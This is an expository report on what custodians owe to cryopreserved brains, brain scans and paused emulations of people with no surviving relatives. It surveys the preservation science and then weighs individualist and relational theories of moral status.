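# What is owed to stored and emulated persons who have no surviving relatives or community

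## What can be stored, and the decisions a custodian faces

Cryonics is the practice of storing the body or brain of someone who has legally died, at very low temperature, in the hope that later medicine can bring the person back. Robert Ettinger, a Michigan physics teacher, made the case for it in *The Prospect of Immortality* in 1964. In 1967 the Cryonics Society of California preserved the first human being, a psychology professor named James Bedford, whose body remains in storage. A newer proposal, whole brain emulation, is to build a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce how that brain works. An emulated person, if one is possible, would be someone whose mind runs as such a model. Nobody has yet brought a person back from storage or run a human mind on a computer.

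A frozen brain can outlast everyone who knew the person it came from. The organisation storing it then holds something that might, on some views, be that person, or might one day become that person again. This raises a question about what the living owe that ordinary death rarely raises, since a corpse has no prospect of waking.

In this report, a stored record is a preserved brain, a brain scan or a paused emulation. The term leaves open whether a person still exists in it. The custodian is the person or organisation that physically controls the record. Revival means restoring a record to conscious life, either by repairing the brain or by running an emulation. A person without survivors has no living relative, friend or community that knows or speaks for them.

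### Brains and bodies in the cold

Cold preserves tissue by slowing chemical reactions. According to Song and Dever's *Brain Freeze*, every 10 °C drop halves their rate, and liquid nitrogen halves it 22 times, so tissue ages about as much in 48 days as it would in one second when warm. Aurelia Song developed a rival preservation method, so this is an insider's account, though often an unflattering one.

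At Alcor, the largest of the three main cryonics organisations, a team cools the body soon after death, injects a blood thinner and keeps the blood moving with chest compressions. A heart bypass machine replaces the blood, first with a clear solution and then with cryoprotectant, a mixture that contains antifreeze. If the cryoprotectant is concentrated enough, the water in the tissue sets into a glass instead of forming ice, which is called vitrification. The team then stores the body in a vacuum-insulated container of liquid nitrogen.

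If all this goes well, the cells stay in place, along with the synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells communicate. Often it doesn't, because ice crushes the connections between cells and a brain without oxygen deteriorates fast. Mike Darwin and Jerry Leaf, who worked at Alcor, measured the effect of oxygen loss in cats by varying the time between the last heartbeat and the start of the bypass machine. Brains treated at once took up the solutions perfectly. After a 30-minute wait, extensive damage to the synapses was visible under an electron microscope, even though the tissue often looked fine under an ordinary one.

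Human cases involve longer delays than that. People die at night or after days in a coma, and relatives don't always make the phone call. Song and Dever note that when someone dies alone, the call can come days late or even later. A lack of family can therefore harm a stored person before storage begins, because people with nobody to speak for them will tend to have worse records.

Cryoprotectant also does some harm, because it draws water out of the brain. In experiments from 2026, whose abstract the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, researchers vitrified and rewarmed rabbit brains. They saw no ice damage, but the brains had shrunk enough to distort and hide fine detail. Samples of human cortex looked similar, with dried-out but mostly intact cells and synapses. The nerve cells regained their normal shape when the researchers partly diluted the cryoprotectant. The human samples came from a man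 whose brain had gone through two days of low oxygen before legal death and three hours without circulation after it, according to *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, an online discussion of the work. The samples then spent four years in liquid nitrogen. The human evidence is limited to cortex samples from one patient, but his case is much closer than a laboratory rabbit's to what an archive would hold.

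To revive someone from this state, doctors would have to rewarm the brain without new injury, undo the damage from shrinkage and lost oxygen, and cure whatever the person died of. Ettinger imagined surgical machines that would repair a frozen brain cell by cell over decades or centuries. The nearest results so far are modest. Darwin and Leaf revived dogs after washing out their blood and cooling them only to just above freezing, without cryoprotectant.

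### Chemically fixed brains

A fixative such as formaldehyde bonds the molecules of the brain into a lattice that holds even the proteins in place. Neuroscientists use it routinely before they photograph tissue. Cryonicists avoided it because they knew of no way to undo the fixation and bring the animal back to life. Song's method, aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, combines the two traditions by fixing the brain first, slowly adding cryoprotectant, and then vitrifying the brain.

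Whether this counts as an advance depends on the test. Darwin judged a procedure by how many of its steps an animal could survive when he applied and reversed them one at a time. In 2010 the neuroscientist Ken Hayworth proposed that a method works if every synapse in the preserved brain looks as crisp as in a living one, on the grounds that memory and personality lie in that structure. Fixation fails Darwin's test outright but does very well on Hayworth's. Hayworth co-founded the nonprofit Brain Preservation Foundation, which offered a prize for preserving the connectome, the complete pattern of synaptic connections, of a whole large mammal brain. The foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* documents the pig brain preserved with Song's method, and Song won the foundation's prizes for small and large mammals.

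By 2026 the method had moved closer to human use. Future Timeline's *Brain cryopreservation takes a notable step forward* (2026) reports that a team linked to Song's company Nectome preserved whole pig brains after the heart had stopped. The work is a preprint that had not passed peer review. The team found that it had about 14 minutes after cardiac arrest to start pumping solutions through the brain. Within that window, membranes and synapses were well preserved and the researchers could trace nerve fibres in three dimensions, but the brains recovered no activity. The researchers suggest storage at about −35 °C, which is far less demanding than liquid nitrogen, and estimate that key molecules might degrade by as little as 0.1% over some 6,000 years. That estimate is a projection from chemistry that no experiment has tested over a comparable period.

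Many fixed brains have had much rougher treatment. Brain banks, which keep tissue for research, commonly store it in fluid. Garrood, Keberle and colleagues note in *Aldehyde-based cryopreservation of whole brains* that fluid storage can maintain the form of the tissue for decades while some molecules become steadily harder to detect. *Preservation of cellular structure via immersion fixation in brain banking* examined human brains that had simply soaked in fixative. Synapses were still visible, and researchers could follow insulated nerve fibres from image to image even after delays of up to 27 hours. They also saw bubbles in the tissue and fraying of the fibres' insulation. These results cover at least the surface of the brain; the interior may be less well preserved.

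A chemically fixed brain will not restart on warming. Reviving it would require either scanning it and running the result as an emulation, or reversing the fixation throughout the brain with a technique nobody has invented.

### Scans that nobody has run

A brain scan is a data file that contains only what the instrument resolved. If technicians had to slice the brain to make the scan, nobody can rescan the brain to recover what they missed. Like other old data, the file can become unusable because the disk is corrupted or no one can read the format. But a custodian can duplicate it perfectly. Copies are two or more records, or running emulations, made from the same person.

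The largest complete wiring map of any brain is of a male fruit fly, covering 166,700 neurons in its brain and nerve cord. An international consortium published it in September 2026, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). The team cut the tissue into extremely thin slices, photographed them with electron microscopes, and joined millions of images into a three-dimensional reconstruction using AI and human proofreaders. The reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. A 2024 map of a female fly's brain covered about 140,000 neurons, and the next targets are small fish, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*.

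A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, and estimates of the cost of mapping it differ enormously. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated $200–300 million for imaging and a further $7–21 billion for human proofreading, with up to 17 years of work. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, which cites those figures, now estimates about five years and $100 million, using a polymer that swells tissue to twenty times its size, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and an AI system that takes over much of the proofreading. The lower figure is a forecast by someone who has written a roadmap for the field, and no one has yet mapped a mouse brain at that price.

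The gap matters a great deal for human brains, which have about 86 billion neurons. Scaling the Wellcome Trust's proofreading figures by neuron count gives roughly $9–26 trillion for one person, while the newer estimate gives about $120 billion. Neither number is very reliable, since methods will improve and larger brains bring problems of their own, but no custodian could afford even the lower figure today.

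A wiring map would not be enough to run a mind either. The Asimov Press essay proposes that an emulation needs at least the wiring, certain cells other than neurons, modulating systems such as hormones, an accurate model of neural activity, and the way activity changes the wiring over time. No existing brain model has all of these. A scan made today might therefore lack something essential, and the custodian would have no way of knowing.

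### Paused emulations

A paused emulation would be a program that had run as a person's mind and was then stopped, with its complete state saved. None exists, but one would preserve more than any other kind of record, including whatever the emulated person had learned while running. Revival would need only the right software and enough computing power. The custodian could still lose the emulation if the file were damaged or the last machine able to run it were scrapped.

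Current brain models are a long way from this. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley fed simulated sugar signals into a model built on the female fly's wiring, and the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. Researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons the same year, but they guessed the wiring from a coarse MRI scan, and their supercomputer needed about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a simulation of the mouse cortex on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Its builders drew on general databases of cells and connections, so it doesn't model any particular mouse's cortex.

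Lifelike behaviour is also poor evidence that a model is faithful. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and three co-authors (2026) connected a worm's wiring map to a simulated fly's body and trained a network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The virtual fly walked very realistically, even though its nervous system was modelled on a worm's. If a custodian one day starts up an emulation and it talks like the dead person, its speech will likewise be poor evidence that the emulation is faithful.

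### What physicians estimate

Since no one can test revival, some researchers have asked experts to estimate its prospects. In *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026) surveyed 334 paid US physicians, 150 in primary care and 184 in other specialties, in October 2025 through Sermo, an online platform for verified health professionals. In the central question, they described an elderly patient whom a team had preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, with imaging and biopsies that showed intact structure down to the synapses and key molecules. They asked how probable it was that the brain still held a significant amount of the information behind long-term memory and personality, such that revival might be technologically possible even in the distant future.

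The median answer was 25.5%, and it ranged only from about 20% to 30% across specialties. On a separate question, 27.9% of respondents found it plausible that preservation could allow some form of revival, and 47.0% found it implausible. In an earlier survey by the same team, neuroscientists gave a median answer of 40% when asked whether current methods would be adequate under ideal conditions.

The 25.5% figure concerns only whether information is retained, under conditions that the question stipulated to be excellent. It doesn't cover the chance that anyone will build the technology, or that the person who wakes would be the one who died, which some respondents doubted in their comments. The paper blurs this distinction by comparing the figure with the 22% of patients who survive to hospital admission after resuscitation for a cardiac arrest outside hospital, even though those patients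 actually survived. Two of the three authors give affiliations with the European Biostasis Foundation and a company called Apex Neuroscience, and Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book in favour of abolishing death. This doesn't invalidate the survey, but people in the field wrote its questions, and the estimates are outsiders' guesses.

### Chatbots that imitate the dead

Some software already speaks in the voice of dead people, and it differs from a stored record. Kozlovski and Makhortykh (2025), in *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems*, use the term "digital duplicates" for AI systems that imitate particular individuals. Examples include "griefbots" or "deadbots", which impersonate a dead person to comfort the bereaved, and DigiDan, a text system that researchers built to test whether experts could tell its output from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writing. The Shoah Foundation's *Dimensions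 in Testimony*, a simpler system, matches a visitor's question to the closest answer that a Holocaust survivor recorded on video.

Griefbots copy a person's manner of speaking from texts and recordings, and their makers don't examine the person's brain. A fixed brain in a freezer might still contain memories that the person never told anyone, which a griefbot would lack however convincing it may be in conversation. Griefbots raise their own questions about consent and deception, but they give no reason to think that the dead person could wake.

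### Moral status, duties and special ties

*The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that an entity has moral status if and only if it matters morally, to some degree, for its own sake. For example, most people think that leaving a dog shut in a hot car is wrong because of what happens to the dog, whoever owns it. Many philosophers add that a being with moral status can be wronged, so whoever mistreats it owes something to it and not merely to bystanders.

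A direct duty is one we owe to the being it concerns, such as the duty not to trip a stranger. An indirect duty concerns one thing but is owed to someone else. For example, we owe it to a neighbour not to scratch their car. Immanuel Kant thought our duties concerning animals were indirect, and that cruelty to animals was wrong because it could lead people to mistreat human beings.

A special obligation arises from a particular tie, such as parenthood, a promise or a contract. A father picking up his daughter from school has to take her home, but he has no such duty to the other children there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a tie of this kind adds a reason without changing anyone's moral status. It may be worse for a parent to kill his own child than to kill a stranger's, but the two children have the same moral status.

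Whether a custodian's duties concerning a stored record outlast the person's relatives depends on whom the custodian owes them to. If the duties are only indirect, and all owed to the family, they end when the last relative dies. If the custodian owes something to the stored person directly, the person loses a visitor and a witness when that relative dies, but the custodian still has the duty.

### An archive of 10,000 records

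In a hypothetical archive, one custodian holds 10,000 stored records of all four kinds. Living relatives ask after 400 of them, and the other 9,600 come from persons without survivors. This archive is much larger than any that exists, since cryonics organisations report several hundred preserved patients worldwide. But time alone could produce these proportions, as families die out and their records remain.

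The custodian can't conclude from the physicians' median that some 2,550 of the people in the archive could wake. That estimate assumed a brain in excellent condition, and many of these brains reached the freezer late. Nor does the custodian start from a position of comfort, given that the first cryonics organisations depended on payments from relatives and let most of their clients thaw when the money stopped. The decisions come in roughly this order:

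1. What does the archive hold? The custodian has to establish the kind and condition of each record, and whether it could support revival at all.
2. Who speaks for each record? For 400 there is a relative to ask. For the rest there may be a contract, a letter of instructions or nothing.
3. Should the archive keep the record or delete it, and who pays for storage? Deletion rules out every later choice.
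4. If revival becomes possible, should anyone attempt it for a person whom no one living knows and whose wishes may be unclear?
5. How should the custodian and the wider society treat whoever wakes, possibly with no money, no home and no one to call?
6. When there is room or money for only some of the thousands, who comes first, and do several copies of one person count once or several times?

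## Whether a person's moral claims depend on being remembered or cared for

Suppose an archive holds two equally well-preserved records. A granddaughter writes every year to ask about one, and nobody has asked about the other for eighty years. If the custodian had to give one up, the second would be the easier choice because nobody would complain. Whether giving it up would also be less wrong depends on where moral status comes from.

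In *An African Theory of Moral Status*, the philosopher Thaddeus Metz (2011) distinguishes individualist from relational theories. Individualist theories base a being's moral status on something internal to it, such as the ability to feel pain or to reason, while relational theories base it on the being's actual or possible interaction with others. For an individualist, losing a family may matter a great deal in practice, but it can't lower anyone's moral status. Some relational theories imply, or seem to imply, that such a loss can lower it.

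### Theories on which ties could matter

Nel Noddings, an American philosopher of education, published an early version of the ethics of care in 1984. Care ethicists start from relationships between people who look after one another rather than from general principles. As Metz reads Noddings's early work, a being has moral status to the extent that it responds, or would respond, to someone who cares for it, as an infant does when it settles in a parent's arms. People already in such a relationship must respond to each other's needs. Where no relationship exists yet, the duty binds only someone who wishes to enter one or is able to. Metz objects that this leaves out starving strangers who would never show any appreciation, and Alzheimer's patients who no longer react to care.

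A stored record doesn't respond to anything, so the early theory offers little to anyone in the archive, and least to people without survivors. If the granddaughter knew her grandfather while he could still respond, she may have a duty to him because of that relationship. Nobody alive has had such a relationship with the person in the other container. A defender could say that this person would respond once revived, but then the duty depends on a technology that doesn't exist. Noddings later dropped the restriction, but Metz complains that newer versions of care ethics don't say precisely what moral status rests on instead.

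Other views make moral status depend on membership of a community. Metz draws on a southern African saying, "A person is a person through other persons." "Person" is a term of praise here, since people become more fully persons by living well with others. Metz also cites the South African Archbishop Desmond Tutu, who called social harmony the greatest good, and the Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti, who wrote that on the African view the community defines someone as a person, and no isolated quality such as rationality, will or memory does. Metz develops two theories of moral status from these remarks, though he doesn't claim that either man held them. In the first, the harmonious relationship itself has moral status, while in the second, individuals have it, but only as parts of an existing community.

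Either theory would weaken the moral claims of a person without survivors, who no longer has a place in any relationship or community among the living. It might weaken them less if communities include the dead. In *A critique of Thad Metz's African theory of moral status*, Motsamai Molefe (2017) notes that Africans typically count ancestors and the not-yet-born as members alongside the living. But even this wider membership may not last. The Kenyan theologian John Mbiti, who surveyed African religions in 1969, described a widespread belief that the dead remain "living-dead" only as long as someone who knew them by name is still alive.

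In *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing* (2025), the philosophers of technology David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh reject what they call the properties approach, in which one decides which property is enough for moral status and then checks whether an entity has it. They doubt that anyone can justify the choice of property or be certain that a given entity has it. They argue that in practice people first treat another being as somebody or as something, and then attribute to it the properties that would justify the treatment. On this view, moral status arises in the encounter and in the language and customs that shape it.

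Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's doubt about checking properties applies well to stored persons, because nobody can yet check what a vitrified brain retains. It is less clear what their view implies for a person without survivors. A custodian who looks after a human body has arguably already met somebody, and has to respond whether or not there is a family. But nobody may ever encounter a scan on a backup disk. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh observe that language, technology and missing social relations turn animals into objects, a "what" instead of a "who", and they want people to examine such practices critically. A catalogue number and a sealed steel container could easily have the same effect on a person.

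Contractualists derive morality from rules that people could reasonably accept, so they have difficulty explaining what is owed to anyone who can't take part in the agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one answer, which is that people may reasonably opt out of any agreement that gives too little moral status to their children and others they care about. This protects the helpless through the people who love them. In the archive, only the 400 would have someone to refuse on their behalf. Philosophers dispute whether this kind of protection is for the helpless person's sake at all. A contractualist could extend protection to the other 9,600 by pointing out that every stored person was once able to refuse an agreement, and that anyone now living might be frozen and outlast their own family. That answer relies on what the stored person could once have demanded, so it doesn't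 depend on their having relatives.

### Crusoe, the hermit and the prisoner

Metz tests the membership views on people who clearly matter but have no community. Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, has no existing relationships. A hermit lives without other people by choice, and a prisoner in solitary confinement by force. If moral status depended on actual ties, a passing sailor could shoot at Crusoe for fun and a guard could let the prisoner starve without wronging them. Metz thinks that such people surely deserve moral consideration for their own sakes, and few people would disagree.

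Noddings's early theory does somewhat better with Crusoe, who would respond warmly to a rescuer. But the sailor has no relationship with him yet, so the duty to rescue him is only conditional. The prisoner is a harder case, because long isolation may leave him unable to respond to kindness, and the theory then implies that the guards owe him less than they did when they locked him up. Any theory that ties status to response has this problem, since neglect can destroy a person's ability to respond and therefore their claim not to be neglected. The problem is fairly serious for an archive, because a custodian who let records deteriorate would reduce its own obligations.

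Gunkel and Coeckelbergh don't discuss these cases, but their reply to the charge of relativism suggests what they could say. Critics worry that if moral status depends on social context, any standard is acceptable. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that a community has to work out its standards cooperatively, and that a status, once established, becomes a social fact which no individual can change at will. This would protect Crusoe, because his society settled long ago that human beings matter, and the sailor can't change that alone. It does much less for a stored person, because no society has yet settled what a stored person is, and the first custodians to decide would be creating the social fact themselves.

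Henrik Skaug Sætra raises a second objection, that the relational approach still relies on properties because how we relate to others depends on what they are like. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that they don't want to do without properties, but that people respond to another being first and then read into it the properties that seem to justify their response. This may often describe how people behave, but it doesn't show that their responses are correct. One custodian might treat a record as a patient while another treats the same record as laboratory waste, and each could find properties to support their choice. Presumably one of them would be mistaken, and it is difficult to explain the mistake without mentioning something about the record.

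Actual ties, then, are unlikely to be the source of moral status. But Crusoe, the hermit and the prisoner are all conscious, so these cases can't establish that a stored record has moral status in the first place. A closer case would be a hermit whom a hiker finds unconscious and very cold, with no sign of a heartbeat. The hiker ought to try to warm and resuscitate him, whether or not he has a family. The archive differs in how long the condition lasts and how little anyone can do about it.

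### Metz's alternative: a capacity for community

Metz keeps the idea that morality is about community but replaces actual relationships with possible ones. In his account, a communal relationship has two parts. People identify with each other when they think of themselves as a "we" and coordinate their behaviour towards shared ends. They exhibit solidarity when they help each other for the other's sake and share in each other's fortunes. Coates, in *Sentience, communal relations and moral status*, illustrates how either part can exist without the other. Members of a corporation may think of themselves as a "we" without caring about one another's good, while a philanthropist may care about people without any sense of belonging with them. A communal relationship in Metz's sense needs some of both, and a good family is the standard example.

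A being that can be both a subject and an object of such a relationship, giving and receiving, has full moral status. A being that can only be an object of it, such as a dog, has partial moral status, and a rock, which can be neither, has none. "Can" here means that the being could take part without any change to its nature. According to Metz, a being keeps its capacity to receive even if other people don't know of it, have false beliefs about it, or find it frightening or disgusting. Someone who is asleep, drunk, or too sick to help anybody likewise keeps the capacity to give.

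The first item on that list is the situation of a person without survivors. Metz holds that having nobody who knows you prevents a relationship but doesn't affect your moral status. He made the point more strongly in a chapter for Tosam and Masitera's *African Agrarian Philosophy* (2023), after a critic took him to mean that animals gain moral status only when people choose to care for them. Metz replied that people ought, roughly, to enter into community with a being because they can. If that is right, the eighty years of silence around the second record can't count against the person it came from, and might even be a failure by the living.

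Metz's account does allow one kind of isolation to matter. He says that beings in another galaxy would have no moral status in relation to us if we could do nothing for or against them, though they might still have great value. This exemption doesn't apply to a custodian of stored or emulated persons, since it controls their power supply and can delete them.

### Whether a stored record has the capacity "by its nature"

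Metz's list settles the question of the missing family but not the question of storage. One could argue that a stored person is like someone asleep or very ill. A sick person may need treatment before being able to help others, and Metz treats this as a mere obstacle. A vitrified brain also needs treatment. Nobody has invented that treatment, but inventing it presumably wouldn't change the patient's nature.

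Metz's distinction between a capacity and a potential supports a strong argument on the other side. In his view, an early foetus has no moral status because it has the potential for community but lacks the capacity. He says he draws the line there because he believes that early abortion is permissible and infanticide is wrong, and he suggests that people who disagree should build a relational theory on potential instead. An embryo usually develops without new technology. If it still has only potential, a frozen brain that has to wait for the medicine of a distant century seems to have less.

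The comparison probably turns on what is already there. An embryo has no nerve cells with which to recognise or care about anyone, and its body still has to build them. In a well-preserved brain, the structures that supported this particular person's friendships would be in place, although stopped. This looks more like a blocked capacity than a potential. If so, the answer will differ between kinds of record:

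- A paused emulation has the best case, because nothing in it needs building or repair. Someone only has to run it.
- A vitrified brain in good condition has a reasonable case, if repair would restore the same organ and not replace it.
- The case for a chemically fixed brain depends on the route to revival. If the only way is to scan it and run the scan, the thing that later makes friends is the emulation, and the brain was a source of information for it.
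- A scan that nobody has run resembles a very detailed plan. Someone who thinks that a person is a pattern of information will see little difference between this and a paused emulation, and someone who thinks that a person is a living organism will see a large one.
- A badly damaged record has no capacity on any reading.

Metz also requires that a being's life can go better or worse, which isn't obviously true of anything while it is frozen. Coates argues that Metz has no good reason to restrict moral status to beings that can feel, and extends some status to plants and even to lifeless parts of nature. Metz made the restriction to exclude things like knives, which can be good of their kind without our owing them anything. Dropping it would make it easier to include a frozen brain, but a custodian who relied on this would be protecting the brain on much the same grounds as a river, and the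 person who signed up for storage is unlikely to have had that in mind.

### Molefe's objection about the dead

Molefe argues that Metz's theory can't explain duties to the dead. Metz had suggested that a dead human body has some moral status, citing the horror of Nazis using the bodies of murdered Jews for soap and pillow stuffing. But a corpse can neither care for anyone nor be better or worse off. Metz denies moral status to embryos for this reason, and Molefe sees no basis for treating a corpse differently. He adds that a dead person, unlike a rock, once had the relevant abilities, but that Metz doesn't explain what difference it makes to have lost them completely.

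In his chapter for Tosam and Masitera, Metz replies that rival theories do no better, since a corpse doesn't feel, reason or live. He isn't sure that dead bodies have moral status. Abusing a corpse may instead wrong the surviving relatives and associates, or the person who once inhabited the body, and he finds these explanations fairly convincing. The first explanation doesn't apply to the 9,600, because they have no surviving relatives or associates. The second depends on whether one can wrong a person who no longer exists, which is a separate dispute.

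Metz also offers two ways to extend his theory for readers who are certain that we owe something to the dead body itself. One is to include any being that recently had the capacity for community. He says "recently" because someone who died thousands of years ago may by now be soil or oil. Taken literally, this would mean that stored people's status fades over the same decades in which their families die out. But Metz's reason concerns decay, which cold storage is meant to prevent. After 300 years in liquid nitrogen, a brain could be in better condition than an ordinary corpse after a week. If "recently" stands in for how much of the person's structure remains, the time since death shouldn't itself matter.

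The other extension relies on the idea that we can regard a dead body as part of a "we", even though we can't benefit it. Metz says this would give the body a lower status than a living animal's. This status, too, requires only that people could think of the dead in this way, not that anyone does.

Both replies assume that the person has died, which Metz defines for this purpose as the permanent end of a person's existence. If a person can be revived from a record, they may not have died in this sense. Molefe's objection would then not apply to the record, and the custodian would again face the question about capacity.

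### The person and the relationship

A different worry about relational theories, which philosophers call the focus problem, is that they value the wrong thing. Molefe (2017), in *Relational Ethics and Partiality*, describes a parent whose daughter is drowning. The parent should be thinking about the girl and the danger she is in. A parent who jumps in because the parent–child relationship is valuable is thinking about the relationship instead, and the daughter matters as the one who fills a role in it.

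Molefe directs it at Metz's 2007 theory of right action, according to which an action is right insofar as it honours relationships that combine identity with solidarity. Molefe infers that a stranger who saves the girl hasn't done something fully right, because the two don't already recognise each other as members of a "we". This would be awkward for a custodian, because staff who never met the stored people are in the stranger's position. Whatever they did for the 9,600 would fall short of what a relative does for one of the 400.

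Molefe's reading seems too strict, however. He quotes Metz as saying that goodwill without shared identity is worth more than shared identity without goodwill, and that both together are better still. On this view, the stranger's rescue is less than ideal but may still be right. The theory under attack is also different from Metz's theory of moral status, which gives that status to individuals who could take part in a relationship, not to the relationship itself.

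In the Tosam and Masitera chapter, Metz answers another of Molefe's objections by pointing out that a thing can matter for its own sake because of a relation. A rare thing, for example, may be more valuable in itself because it is rare, even though its rarity depends on how it compares with others. In the same way, a person could matter for her own sake because of her ability to relate to others. This is a fair answer to the charge that relational theories treat people as mere means. But it still seems odd that the girl's claim to rescue should rest on her ability to be a friend and not simply on the life she stands to lose, and an individualist doesn't have to explain this.

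### A parent's two reasons

The philosophers James Rachels and Jeff McMahan have defended moral individualism. According to Delon's *Relational nonhuman personhood*, its defenders hold that only an individual's intrinsic properties determine its moral status, whatever social or biological groups it belongs to. Individualists disagree about which intrinsic properties count, but being remembered isn't one, because it is a fact about other people's minds.

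The individualist can still explain why families matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a parent has at least two reasons not to kill his own child. The first is the child's moral status, which gives every moral agent, even an intelligent Martian, a reason not to kill the child. The second is being the child's parent. If the parents die, nobody has the second reason, but everyone still has the first because it never depended on the parents. An orphan is in greater danger than other children, but killing an orphan wrongs the child no less.

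The same reasoning applies to a stored person, if a stored person has moral status. When the granddaughter dies, her special reason to protect her grandfather's record ends, but the custodian and everyone else still have their reasons to protect it. McMahan lists social circumstances, along with age, intelligence and temperament, among the factors commonly thought to make no difference to how wrong it is to kill someone with full moral status.

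On some views, full moral status gives others strong reasons to aid a person and treat them fairly, as well as not to kill them. Someone distributing goods among people generally has to consider fairness, while a farmer dividing feed between cows and chickens does not. So if all the stored people in the archive have full status, the custodian would need a justification for maintaining the 400 carefully and the 9,600 carelessly. The granddaughter's grief might provide one, since she also has interests, but that reason would be for her sake and would not show that some stored people matter more than others.

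People easily mistake the amount of care someone receives for the amount they deserve. Metz argued that we do much more for severely disabled human beings than for animals, and that this is evidence of our greater ability to enter into community with them. Molefe answers with the case of a wealthy employer who does far more for her pet than for her maid's brain-injured daughter, and who may even feel closer to the pet. We shouldn't conclude from this that the pet has higher moral status. Metz replies that he meant the behaviour of human beings in general, not of one employer. Molefe's example is more instructive for an archive, where relatives may visit only some of the containers. Those visits reflect affection and family survival, and a custodian can't infer anyone's moral status from them.

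The argument from two reasons assumes that the first reason doesn't depend on ties. Noddings's early theory and the membership views deny this, so the argument won't persuade someone who holds one of those views on its own. The cases of Crusoe and the prisoner support the assumption, because nobody has a special reason to protect them and yet it would plainly be wrong to kill them.

It also leaves a practical problem, because a reason that everyone has may be one that nobody acts on, as happened with the early cryonics clients whose relatives stopped paying. The political philosopher Robert Goodin suggested that many special duties are general duties that a society has assigned to particular people. On this view, a person without survivors has lost everyone assigned to protect them.

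### The case against moral individualism

Individualists have often argued that special relationships can't be a source of moral status, because these relationships give reasons only to particular people, while moral status is supposed to give reasons to everyone. Philosophers call the first kind of reason agent-relative and the second agent-neutral. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics* treats duties of special relationship as obviously agent-relative, and gives the example of a parent's special reason to further a daughter's interests.

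Elizabeth Bell (2023), in *Against Moral Individualism*, disputes the middle step. She argues that on either of the two main ways of drawing the distinction, a morally important relationship can still give reasons to everyone. For instance, the fact that a girl is somebody's daughter might give a stranger, and not only her parents, a reason to spare her. The distinction is also less settled than it looks, since philosophers have often drawn it in mutually incompatible ways, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*.

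Bell applies her argument to a dispute about animals. Some philosophers claim that if an animal has the same mental abilities as a severely disabled human being, the two must have the same moral status. Others reply that the human being has a family and belongs to a human community. Individualists usually dismiss this reply because they think such ties give reasons only to the people who have them, but if Bell is right, they need a better answer.

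If having a living relative gives everyone a reason to protect a person, then the custodian also loses that reason when the last relative dies. The two-reasons argument would then have separated the two kinds of reason incorrectly.

The damage is limited, though, because Bell argues against the claim that only intrinsic properties can ground moral status. One can reject that claim and still think that the ability to feel or reason is enough by itself, with relationships as a further source of status for beings who lack those abilities. The kind of relationship also matters. Everyone in the archive was someone's child, and that remains true even if nobody loves them now. A theorist who grounds moral status in relationships would have to explain why current relationships count and past ones don't, which Crusoe's case makes difficult.

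Delon, who also rejects moral individualism, shows that one can do so without abandoning isolated people. Delon holds that persons and communities constitute each other, so that we can't understand either without the other. The argument builds on Henry Richardson's definition of the moral community as the open-ended set of individuals who can wrong one another or suffer a wrong. On this definition, someone whose own community has disappeared still belongs to the moral community if they can suffer a wrong, even without friends. The custodian and the stored person would both be members as soon as the custodian could wrong the stored person.

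Delon adds that a being may have a claim without being able to assert it. Animals can't blame us for mistreating them, but third parties can do so on their behalf, and the same is true of much of what we owe small children. The lack of complaints on behalf of the second record is therefore no evidence that destroying it would wrong nobody. A complaint would just have to come from someone outside the family.

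### Remembering and being forgotten

Even if forgetting people doesn't lower their moral status, the living might still owe it to them to remember. The Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit considers whether such a duty exists in *The Ethics of Memory* (2002). He discusses an army officer who outraged the public when he couldn't recall, in an interview, the name of a soldier killed under his command. Margalit asks why the name should matter so much, given that the officer remembered the incident and the death.

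Margalit's answer relies on a distinction between thick and thin relations. Thick relations, such as those with our parents, friends, lovers and compatriots, rest on a shared past, while thin relations connect us to strangers because we are all human. He calls what we owe to those close to us "ethics" and what we owe to everyone "morality". Memory holds thick relations together, so the duty to remember belongs mainly to ethics. A friend who forgets you has damaged the friendship, but a stranger who has never heard of you has done nothing wrong and still owes you respect. Margalit makes an exception for atrocities such as enslavement and mass extermination, which he thinks humanity as a whole should remember.

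On this division, nobody in particular has a duty to remember most of the 9,600, because the people who had that duty are dead. The stored persons are still owed respect, which on Margalit's account never depended on memory. This fits the argument from two reasons quite closely, although Margalit reasons differently. A custodian is a slightly unusual case because it has had each person in its care for decades. It may have acquired a thicker tie to them than a stranger has, as the officer had with his soldier, but looking after a container is at most a very one-sided form of shared past.

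If moral status depended on being remembered, a notorious murderer would have more of it than a quiet neighbour, and would keep it for longer. Remembering a person can also conflict with respecting her. Some people want to be forgotten, and a stranger who went through a stored person's letters in order to remember her might be invading her privacy.

Being forgotten is still a loss. A relative may know that the label on a container is wrong, or that the man inside changed his mind about revival in his last month. When the relative dies, that knowledge is usually lost, and so is the person most likely to notice neglect. A person revived without survivors would also have no relationships to resume and would have to begin with people who share none of their past. If Margalit is right that thick relations need a shared past, strangers can't offer such relations on the day of revival, however kind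 they are. Some people also hope to be remembered, and whether the failure of that hope can harm them afterwards is part of the dispute about harm to the dead.

None of these losses makes it more acceptable to destroy the record. Suppose a fire burns the archive's index but leaves every container intact. The custodian no longer knows who anyone is and can't carry out their wishes, and a revived person might never learn their family's names. But the fire hasn't changed the brains, so if destroying one would have wronged somebody before the fire, it would wrong somebody now. Similarly, hospital staff treat an unconscious patient who has no papers without waiting to learn the patient's name.

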